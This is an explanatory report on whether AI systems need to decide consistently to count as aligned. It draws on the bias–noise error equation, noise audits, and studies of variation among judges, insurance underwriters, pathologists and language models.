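# Consistency and correctness in AI decisions: does it matter for alignment that a system decides the same way each time?

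## What consistency, bias, noise and correctness mean

A decision-maker is consistent if it gives the same answer whenever the same case comes up, and correct if that answer is right. Courts, insurers and hospitals want both from their staff. The distinction also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), since language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question differently each time.

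A longtime customer of a financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. Both offices had the same guidelines, yet they gave very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. *Noise*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, presents this as a case of inconsistency. Comparing the two quotes does show that the offices were inconsistent, but not which quote was better or whether either was any good.

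Anyone can deliberately put the same question to a language model many times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models pick the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, fifty times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that question. One model gave the same verdict all fifty times on ten of the questions, but on another question 56% of its verdicts differed from the most common one (a figure above half is possible because the models could also declare a tie). Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of this variation may be a reaction to order rather than chance.

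The question is whether an AI system has to decide the same way each time to count as aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a common definition of alignment, which is ensuring that a system's goals, values and behaviour match what its makers or operators intend. Scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so in practice most research aims only at behaviour.

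One side holds that a system which decides by chance cannot be trusted or called aligned. If the intended answer is yes and the system answers yes on eight runs out of ten, then it did not behave as intended on the other two, and the user cannot tell which kind of run they got. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument from engineering: flight software and reactor protection systems must respond identically every time, because a good average is little help when any single outcome is unpredictable. The paper also argues that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

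The other side holds that a system can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. A clinician who got the same diagnosis five times might well mistake the repetition for confidence. On this view, consistency is a risky target because it is easy to measure and looks like quality.

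Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one concept of alignment, "task reliability", on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. This definition already includes consistency. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, names four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Consistency is not among them, though robustness comes close.

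### Five things that go by the name of consistency

In the simplest sense, a system is consistent if it gives the same output each time it is run on the same input. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions), measure this by running each task several times and scoring it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Constant failure gets the top score by design, because they wanted measures of reliability that don't depend on accuracy.

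In a second sense, a system is consistent if it decides the same way when a request is reworded. A customer who writes "cancel my subscription" should get the same outcome as one who writes "end my plan". Researchers disagree about what to call this. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as part of robustness and use "consistency" only for repeated runs, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses "consistency" for behaviour across paraphrases, and reports that models often get a question right in one wording and wrong in another. Two papers that report "consistency" scores may therefore have measured different things.

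Consistency can also mean treating like cases alike. Here the inputs differ, as when two applicants have different files but are alike in every respect that should count. Someone has to decide which respects those are, which can be hard. The data scientist Vasant Dhar, reviewing a book on the subject in the Los Angeles Review of Books, writes that it is easier to establish that two insurance applications are the same than to establish that two crimes are.

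People also use "consistency" to mean agreement between decision-makers, such as two judges in one courthouse or two models on one task. Yagubyan's two models, for example, agreed with each other on only 76% of the questions.

Finally, a set of choices can be consistent in the sense of fitting together logically. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, tested this with a published survey about water quality. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy at yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000. If the advice makes sense, the share of yes votes should fall as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials at a household income of $75,000, including those at $3,000 a year. Asked in a separate round for the most the household should pay, the same model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, and that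 was for a richer household. As repetition, its voting record is flawless. As a set of views about what clean water is worth, it contradicts itself. (Alexander and Kling had not yet swapped the order of the Yes and No options, so a habit of answering yes may be part of the explanation.)

In this report, "consistency" on its own refers to decision consistency, which means giving the same decision whenever the same case, or one alike in every relevant respect, comes up. This includes reworded cases, as long as the rewording doesn't change the right answer. It doesn't include agreement between decision-makers or logical coherence, which keep their own names.

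### Bias, noise and the error equation

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021), a book about variability in judgments that ought to be identical. An excerpt, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, introduces the terms with an example from a shooting range. One team is biased because its shots, though tightly clustered, all land to the same side of the bull's-eye. Another team's shots scatter widely around the bull's-eye with no lean to either side, which makes that team noisy. A team can be both biased and noisy.

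In numbers, the bias of a set of judgments is their average error, and the noise is how far they spread around their own average. The two combine in a simple way. Write t for the true value, x for any one judgment, and m for the average of all the judgments. The error of a judgment, x − t, is the sum of two parts: m − t, which is the same for every judgment, and x − m, which is that judgment's own distance from the average. Squaring the sum gives

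(x − t)² = (m − t)² + 2(m − t)(x − m) + (x − m)²

Now average this over all the judgments. The middle term disappears, because distances from an average always average out to zero. The first term is the bias squared. The last is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and the standard deviation is the usual measure of noise. Hence

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that this equation is "completely trivial" and yet extremely important. It is important because a unit of noise² adds exactly as much to mean squared error as a unit of bias².

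Take an insurance risk for which the right premium is 12 thousand dollars, and five underwriters who quote 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18.

| Quote | Error (quote − 12) | Error squared | Distance from average (quote − 14) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 4 | −4 | 16 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 18 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 16 |
| Average: 14 | 2 (the bias) | 12 (the mean squared error) | 0 | 8 (the noise variance) |

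The bias is 2. Its square, 4, plus the noise, 8, gives 12, so noise makes up two thirds of the total. AI researchers have used noise's share of the total to describe how erratic a model's failures are.

Suppose the insurer removes the noise but not the bias. Every underwriter now quotes 14, and the mean squared error drops from 12 to 4. Every customer also pays 2,000 dollars too much, including the one in five who used to get the right price. If the insurer removes the bias instead, the quotes become 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the mean squared error is 8. In this example, making the underwriters agree reduces the mean squared error more than correcting their average does. Kahneman told Nesterak he suspects that noise is the bigger source of error in many real situations too.

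I would be a mistake to read the equation as a general argument for uniformity, though.

The result depends on the bias staying the same. If the insurer had instead told everyone to copy the underwriter who quotes 18, the noise would be zero but the mean squared error would be 36, three times the original. Agreeing on a single figure produces a lower error than the original scatter if that figure is within about 3.5 (the square root of 12) of the truth, and a higher error if it is further off. Someone has to check which is the case, because it can't be determined from the agreement alone.

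The opposite mistake is to look only at the average. Dhar gives the example of two felons who should each get five years. If one gets three and the other gets seven, the average is right even though both sentences are wrong.

Squaring is also a value judgment, because it counts an overcharge and an undercharge of the same size as equally bad. That may suit premiums, but it suits welfare benefits less well. Sunstein says in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) that with benefits, a society might have to decide whether refusing deserving people is worse than paying undeserving ones. The equation is also for judgments on a numerical scale, so it does not carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions.

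### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the variation in decisions among people in an organisation who are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the judges of one court. It has three sources, and Sunstein's examples from disability and asylum hearings show how they differ.

Level noise comes from some judges being harsher overall, as when Judge Smith is strict with everyone and Judge Jones is lenient. Pattern noise comes from judges ranking cases differently. Judge Williams is reluctant to grant benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and Judge Johnson is the reverse. The two might grant benefits equally often, with no level noise between them, but a claimant's outcome could still depend on which of them hears the case. Occasion noise comes from one judge varying from day to day, such as being strict when tired and lenient when cheerful. Kahneman gave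 The Conversation the example of a fingerprint analyst who, looking only at the print, calls it a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. If the analyst had changed the verdict after hearing about the ballistics evidence, Kahneman would call that bias.

The squares add up here as well: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise². *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses definitions from the book that count occasion noise as a kind of pattern noise and call the rest "stable pattern noise". In this report, "pattern noise" means only the stable part.

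Occasion noise is the only one of the three in which a judge is inconsistent with himself or herself. Judge Smith may be perfectly consistent but too harsh. That harshness is a bias if we look at Smith alone, and part of the noise if we look at the whole court. If Smith decided every case, the level noise would vanish, but Smith's personal error would become the court's bias. The same would happen if a single AI model replaced all the judges.

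Noise is defined as unwanted variability in judgments, so not all variability counts. Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable, and that it becomes noise where people want one answer, as when two doctors diagnose the same patient differently and at least one must be wrong. Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments* still objects that the magazine's 2022 interview with Kahneman suggests too strongly that everyone would be better off deciding alike, and considers a 10% spread among insurance actuaries tolerable. The objection seems fair up to a point. Statistics can show how much judgments vary, but whether that variation is a fault depends on what the judgments are for.

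### Reliability, validity and answers nobody can check

Test designers have older terms for much the same distinction. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects what the test is meant to measure.

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, found a wide gap between consistency and correctness in AI models that read images. They used eye charts for patients who cannot read letters. Each chart shows capital Es pointing left, right, up or down, and the patient reports the directions. On some charts all 61 Es pointed the same way, so a consistent reader would give the same answer for every E, even if that answer was wrong. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, did so on 96% of those charts. Its accuracy across all the E charts was 43.0%, the lowest of the models tested, which a test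 of consistency alone would have missed. It got 0.0% of the Es right on the chart where they all pointed up and 1.4% on the chart where they all pointed down.

Wasif and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends partly on how many answers are acceptable. If every case has exactly one right answer, a system that is always correct must also be consistent. If several answers are acceptable, the system could vary and never be wrong. Consistency and correctness are even less closely linked when a system makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails on the same tasks every time can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. The first agent is more consistent but is not right more often, although its failures are easier to anticipate.

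All of this assumes that someone can look up the right answer, but often nobody can. Dlugos and colleagues, following the book, separate predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, which have none. Sentencing a felon is evaluative because the judge tries to match the punishment to the gravity of the crime. Many predictive judgments cannot be checked either. A doctor who judges that one treatment will work better than another never sees how the same patient would have done on the other.

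For judgments like these, correctness has to mean agreement with the intended standard, so it depends on whose standard is used and on which of that person's standards. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) stresses that a person's intentions, desires and values differ significantly. A model that follows an instruction to the letter every time may be correct by the user's expressed intention but incorrect by the user's values. The paper also argues that expressed intentions may be inadequate because AI systems will face situations for which nobody gave instructions.

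Noise can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare this to looking at shooting targets from behind, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see which teams scatter their shots, but cannot tell the accurate team from the biased one. An organisation can therefore run what they call a noise audit, giving many employees the same case and comparing their answers. Kahneman and colleagues consider this essential because many of their book's conclusions come from judgments whose true answer nobody knows or could know. Critics of consistency as a goal for AI worry that people may measure noise because they can and forget about correctness.

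Economists who survey people about goods without a market price have tried to learn a little more about whether answers are correct when the true value is unknown. Alexander and Kling apply these economists' methods to language models. They test whether answers are reliable, which for a model should include stability from one version to the next. They also test whether answers change as theory predicts and whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree. In the water-quality survey, the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of theory's predictions that could be scored, but their estimates of what the policies were worth were about four and six times the human averages. The humans may be wrong, or the models, or both. Alexander and Kling conclude only that the models' answers are coherent.

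### How a language model arrives at an answer

Sunstein told The Regulatory Review that algorithms might be biased or make big mistakes, but that they "give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy". This is true of a fixed scoring formula but not generally of a language model, which builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at the decisive step "approve" has a probability of 70% and "deny" 30%. At a temperature of 1 the software draws with those odds, so about three in ten applications are denied. At 0.5 the odds become roughly 84 to 16, at 2 they become about 60 to 40, and at 0 the software always picks the more likely token. An early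 draw can also change everything after it, because each later token depends on the text so far. Yagubyan ran the main experiment at a temperature of 1 and then repeated the comparisons at 0. The verdicts became steadier, but some still changed from one run to the next.

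## How far judges, insurers and physicians disagree

Researchers were measuring variation in human decisions long before language models existed. The basic method is to give several people the same case and compare their answers. When judges, insurance underwriters and physicians were tested this way, their answers often differed enough to change a sentence, a price or a diagnosis.

### Judges sentencing the same offender

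Austin and Williams (1977), in *A Survey of Judges' Responses to Simulated Legal Cases*, asked 47 judges to pass sentence in invented cases. For one burglary, the recommended sentences ranged from five years in prison to thirty days and a $100 fine, according to a passage from *Noise* quoted in Econlib's review of the book. This range depends only on the harshest and most lenient judges, so one or two unusual judges could account for most of it.

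Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, had already published the full spread of sentences for one group of federal judges. The participants were all 43 active district judges and seven senior judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Over six weeks they received up to thirty presentence reports, the background files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and sentenced each defendant on paper. That was roughly as many sentences as they normally passed in half a year. Twenty of the reports came from real cases chosen to represent the circuit's usual cases.

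The table shows the prison terms in five of those twenty cases, leaving out fines and any probation that followed prison. Partridge and Eldridge ranked between 39 and 49 sentences in each case, so the twelfth most severe and twelfth least severe mark roughly the top and bottom quarters.

| Offence | Most severe | Twelfth most severe | Median | Twelfth least severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
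| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Distributing narcotics | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | Probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

The disagreement was too widespread to be explained by a few unusual judges. In the extortion case, 12 judges gave 15 years or more and another 12 gave eight years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant at all, and in 12 they still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences. Parole might later narrow the gap between long and short prison terms, but not the gap between prison and probation. Inexperience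 does not explain the disagreement either, since the longer-serving judges showed no sign of agreeing more than the newer ones.

For *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981), interviewers visited 264 federal district judges across the country in the autumn of 1979 and gave them sixteen invented cases. The main analysis covers 208 of them. Each case was a card listing seven facts, such as whether the crime was bank robbery or fraud, how long the offender's record was, and whether the offender had pleaded guilty. The average prison term was seven years. The judges unanimously chose prison in only three of the sixteen cases. In one case the average term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

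Kahneman and Sibony (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'*, report that two randomly chosen judges in this survey gave sentences for the same case that differed by more than 3.5 years on average. A UBS interview with Kahneman puts the gap at four years, and Kahneman and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.4 years in their book. These figures are compatible because, if judgments follow a bell curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13 standard deviations, or 3.8 years here.

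### Harsh judges and judges who rank cases differently

Because every judge in the national survey sentenced the same sixteen offenders, Clancy and colleagues could divide the variation by source. The average sentence across all the cases was 84 months, and bank robbers got 33 months more than that, for an average of 117. A hypothetical judge who is usually 12 months harsher than the others would therefore be expected to give a bank robber 129 months. If the judge actually gives 100, the 12 months of general harshness count as level noise. The 29-month shortfall counts as pattern noise, since the judge is harsh overall but mild towards bank robbers. Squaring such departures and adding them up over all the judges and cases gives each source's share of the total variance.

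| Source of variation | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the cases | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judges who are harsher or milder overall (level noise) | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Interactions, mostly judges reacting differently to particular facts (pattern noise) | 34% | 44% | 58% |

For prison time, differences between the cases explain less than half of the variation. If we count the rest as noise, level noise makes up 38% of it (21 of 55 percentage points) and pattern noise about 62%. The judges disagreed most about how much worse bank robbery is than fraud, which accounts for 11.7 of the 34 percentage points in the bottom row. Some of those 34 points may be occasion noise, but each judge sentenced each offender only once, so we can't separate the effects of a judge's lasting opinions from those of a passing mood.

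The fines show why pattern noise is easy to miss. Many judges cared about the amount of money involved but disagreed about how much weight to give it, and that disagreement accounts for 36% of the variation in the fines. The facts of the case account for another 4%, and anyone who looked only at that figure could think the facts hardly matter.

In the Second Circuit, judges' general harshness explained even less of the disagreement. Partridge and Eldridge ranked fifty judges from harshest to mildest in each of thirteen cases, then averaged each judge's ranks. The middle rank was 25.5, and 29 judges averaged within three places of it. Yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest judges in at least one case and among the ten mildest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient. A defendant who avoided the consistently severe judges would still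 have faced most of the variation in sentences.

Kahneman and Sibony say that pattern noise is usually the largest of the three kinds. They may be right, but the division depends on how researchers measure severity. Clancy and colleagues also combined prison, supervision and fines into a single score, based on how severe each judge considered them. On that score, overall differences between judges accounted for 65% of the variance and interactions for 15%.

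### Parole decisions before and after a meal

To find occasion noise, researchers have to compare the same judge's decisions at different times. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. The researchers suggested that deciding one case after another tires judges, and that tired judges default to the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in prison.

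This only follows if the cases late in a session are like the early ones. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* that they were not. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last within each prison's group. They won parole about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

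Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, pointed to another possible cause of the fall in favourable rulings before a break. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with short ones, which are mostly refusals. Simulations of such a judge produced a decline without any hunger or tiredness. Meals may still have some effect, but a drop from 65% to almost nothing probably greatly overstates it.

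Kahneman's medical example in the UBS interview has a similar weakness. He says that physicians prescribe more opioids and antibiotics and order more tests in the afternoon than in the morning. Tiredness could explain some of that, but some of it could be because different patients come in the afternoon.

### How an insurer measures its own noise

An organisation can do better than this by setting the cases itself. In a noise audit, it does so in five steps.

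1. The organisation picks a decision that many of its employees make separately and that should not depend on who makes it, such as setting a premium.
2. It writes up some realistic cases, with the information that an employee would normally have.
3. A number of employees judge the cases independently, without discussing them. Executives say how far apart they expect the answers to be.
4. For each case, the auditors take every possible pair of employees and divide the difference between their two answers by the average of the two.
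5. They then take the typical value over all the pairs, which is the noise score.

The blogger Jason Collins illustrates the fourth step with prices of $200 and $400. Their difference is $200 and their average is $300, so the score is about two thirds. He then averages the scores of all the pairs. The best-known audit reports the median instead, so half the pairs score above the reported figure and half below.

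That audit took place in 2015 at a large insurance company, where 48 underwriters set premiums for the same risks. The median difference between pairs of underwriters was 55% of the pair's average premium. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of one underwriter who sets an annual premium of $9,500 and another who sets $16,700. The $7,200 difference is 55% of their $13,100 average. The company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%, which around the same average would mean quotes of $12,445 and $13,755.

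The insurance executives' low guess was typical. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 senior executives from various industries also gave a median guess of 10% for how much expert judgments differ. The insurance audit found a median difference of 43% between the payouts that claims adjusters set for identical claims.

The 55% is the gap between a typical pair of quotes. The gap between the highest and lowest of the 48 quotes must be at least as wide, and is probably far wider. Because the audit did not establish the right premium, the 55% doesn't measure how much too high or too low the premiums were.

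Even so, the disagreement found in the audit sets a minimum for the average error. If there is one right premium for the risk in the example, the two underwriters' errors must add up to at least $7,200, the difference between their quotes. If the right premium is $9,500, the second underwriter is wrong by the full amount, and if it is $13,100, each is wrong by half. The quotes are therefore off by at least $3,600 on average. They could be off by much more, since both might be far too high.

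This reasoning assumes there is one right premium. Two competing insurers might reasonably charge different prices because one is more willing to take risks, but two underwriters at the same company have less reason to differ, since the customer is buying from the company and either underwriter might have handled the file. The 55% figure comes from a single company, so it is not an estimate for the industry.

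### Physicians and the kappa statistic

Diagnosis looks like a better test than sentencing or pricing, because a patient usually either has a disease or doesn't. Schmidt and Fonda (1956), in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, compared two psychiatrists' independent diagnoses of each of 426 state hospital patients. The two agreed on the specific disorder in only about half the cases, but on the broad type of illness, such as psychosis or organic disease, in about four fifths.

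Such percentages are hard to compare, because two physicians will sometimes agree by luck, and they will do so more often when there are few diagnoses to choose from. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a statistic called kappa in 1960 to correct for this. Write pₒ for the share of cases on which the two physicians agree. Write pₑ for the share on which they would agree by chance, if each gave out diagnoses in the same proportions as before but without looking at the patients. Then

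kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is the physicians' rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two pathologists each call 90% of slides benign and 10% malignant, and they agree on 90% of the slides. By chance alone, both would say "benign" on 81% of slides (0.9 × 0.9) and "malignant" on 1%, for a total of 82%. Their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Now suppose two psychiatrists choose among ten equally common disorders and agree on half their patients. Chance agreement is 10%, so their kappa is (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), which is also 0.44. Although the psychiatrists agree far less often, both pairs achieve 44% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

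Kappa measures agreement, not correctness, so two physicians who always make the same mistakes score a perfect 1. It also depends on how common each diagnosis is, so comparing kappas from different groups of patients is risky.

Psychiatrists have rewritten their diagnostic manual several times since 1956, partly to improve agreement. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) tested the fifth edition by having two clinicians interview the same patients separately. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses.

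Unlike judges and insurers, pathologists have a physical specimen to examine. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 pathologists each read 60 breast biopsies. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75% matched the consensus of three experts. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (Jackson, Frederick and colleagues, 2017), 49 of the pathologists read the same slides again at least nine months later. The table compares the results.

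| Diagnosis | Agreement with the expert panel | Agreement with another pathologist | Agreement with own earlier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 77% | 84% |

The pathologists were reliable on invasive cancer, where a mistake would be most dangerous, but less reliable on atypia. A pathologist who diagnosed atypia once repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time, just ten points above the rate of agreement between two different pathologists. Kahneman and colleagues believe that occasion noise is generally smaller than the differences between people. For atypia, however, it seems that much of the disagreement would remain even if one pathologist read every slide.

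These figures overstate the problem in ordinary practice. The researchers deliberately included many difficult slides, and the pathologists could not ask a colleague for a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues later estimated in *Variability in Pathologists' Interpretations of Individual Breast Biopsy Slides* (2016) that the expert panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses for the mix of biopsies that American pathologists normally see. The panel isn't infallible either, since its three members all agreed on only 75% of the cases before discussing them.

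Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the Interpretation of Screening Mammograms by US Radiologists*, had a firmer standard because they knew which women turned out to have cancer. They gave 108 radiologists the mammograms of the same 79 women. Some radiologists caught every cancer, while others missed about half. Individual radiologists wrongly flagged between 1% and 64% of the healthy women. Some of this variation may reflect differences in caution more than skill, since a radiologist who flags more women tends to catch more cancers and raise more false alarms.

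### Paper cases and differences of professional opinion

In most of these studies, participants judged files, cards or slides instead of people. In Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021), a criminal defence lawyer complains that the national survey of judges left out the effect of lawyers' advocacy on a sentence. Clancy and colleagues concede that judges might disagree less if they had more than seven facts, and they offer their figures only as a rough guide to real sentencing. Kahneman and Sibony expect judges to disagree more in real courtrooms, because real cases are more complicated.

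Partridge and Eldridge were not very worried that the judges never met the defendants, because a defendant who makes a good impression would probably get a lighter sentence from every judge, leaving the spread much the same. They worried more that nobody would serve the sentences, since a judge inclined to be tough may find it easier to be tough when the sentence is hypothetical. As a check, they looked at how judges with more than five years on the bench sentenced eight cases of kinds that nearly all of them knew well. These judges should have needed less thought to sentence as they would in court, but they disagreed about as widely as the full group.

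*Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) studies candidates in Poland's judicial exam, whose careers depend on the result. They spend 390 minutes on a sentencing task with a detailed case file, and several hundred of them sentence the same offender without knowing what the others decide. Cambridge's Institute of Criminology reports that for one offender, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. On those figures, two random candidates would choose the same type of punishment only about 39% of the time. With so much time and so much at stake, carelessness is very unlikely to explain the disagreement. The candidates were at the start of their careers, so the result may not carry over exactly to experienced judges, though experienced judges in the Second Circuit also disagreed.

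A harder problem is that a sentence has no true value to compare it with, so the argument that the two insurance quotes must be wrong by at least $3,600 on average does not work here. If anything from five to eight years is an acceptable sentence for some crime, one judge can give five and another eight without either making a mistake. The studies show that an offender's sentence depends on the judge, but not how many of the sentences were wrong.

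Some of the variation also comes from judges pursuing different goals. Clancy and colleagues asked the judges for their main goal in some of the cases, and in most of these no goal had majority support. In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave the longest prison terms, and those who hoped to rehabilitate the offender usually gave the shortest. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have been rationalising. Partridge and Eldridge similarly note that each judge in their study could have had a rational and consistent explanation for sentences that looked erratic next to everyone else's. Even Kahneman and colleagues accept that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes.

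Simple Justice goes further and argues that reducing noise makes sentencing more consistent but leaves less room for individual assessment. This is a reasonable warning about crude sentencing rules, but it does not undermine the measurements, because every judge in these studies had the same information about the same offender. Individual assessment justifies treating offenders differently when they differ, so it does not justify one offender getting three years from one judge and twenty from another, unless the judges are entitled to pursue different goals. Whether they are depends on what courts are for, which a noise audit cannot determine.

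Differences in professional philosophy also do little to explain why people disagree with their own earlier judgments. The pathologists who dropped a diagnosis of atypia on the second reading were looking at the same slide and, as far as anyone knows, had the same idea of what atypia is.

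## Whether more consistent human judgment became more accurate

If a pathologist diagnoses atypia from a slide one year and something else from the same slide the next, at least one of the diagnoses must be wrong. This suggests that people would be more accurate if they were more consistent. Researchers have tested this idea on psychologists, hiring experts and judges, and the results support it only partly.

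### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Suppose a doctor scores a set of slides for severity and scores them again some months later. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, is the reliability of the doctor's judgment. Call it r. Test theory then sets a ceiling on accuracy:

correlation with the truth ≤ √r

If the two readings correlate at 0.5, neither can correlate with the true severity above √0.5, or about 0.71.

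To see why, split each score into a stable part, which is what the doctor would give that slide on average over many readings, and a chance part, which changes from one reading to the next. If the chance parts have nothing to do with the truth or with each other, only the stable part can make the two readings agree. Only the stable part can track the truth, too, and the algebra gives

correlation of one reading with the truth = correlation of the stable part with the truth × √r

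The first factor on the right is at most 1, so the whole is at most √r.

The ceiling assumes that the two readings are equally good and that their chance errors are independent. A doctor who remembers the first reading may repeat its errors, which raises r and makes the calculated ceiling too high. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, perhaps because the doctor overcorrects, the calculated ceiling is too low. Two equally good readings that correlate at 0.5 could then each correlate with the truth at up to 0.87.

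High consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the first factor can be anything. A doctor who scores slides only by how dark the stain is might give each slide the same score every time, making r equal to 1, but the scores would be useless if darkness had nothing to do with disease. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so scoring every slide two points too high would not lower it.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how the doctor becomes consistent. If r is 0.5 and the stable part of the doctor's judgment correlates with the truth at 0.8, then one reading correlates with the truth at 0.57, the average of two readings at 0.65, and the average of a great many at nearly 0.8. Averaging reduces the occasion noise but doesn't improve the doctor's fixed opinions. If the doctor instead looks up the first score and repeats it, the two readings agree perfectly, but the correlation with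 the truth is still 0.57.

### Formulas that predict better than the experts they copy

Asking experts to judge every case many times is rarely practical. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried another way of removing the random variation in their judgments. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the questionnaire's 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test these formulas.

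For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula matched the actual diagnoses better than the psychologist did. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas still did better than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula copied from one psychologist | 0.31 |
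| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best weighted sum, fitted to the actual diagnoses | 0.46 |

The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small because the formulas removed some of the psychologists' insight along with the noise. In Goldberg's data, the psychologists' ratings correlated with their own formulas at about 0.77. If everything the formulas missed had been noise, the psychologists' accuracy would have been 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. But their departures from the formulas contained some real insight, which added about 0.05 and brought the total close to the 0.28 in the table. The formulas were still more accurate because the gain from removing the noise outweighed the loss of that insight.

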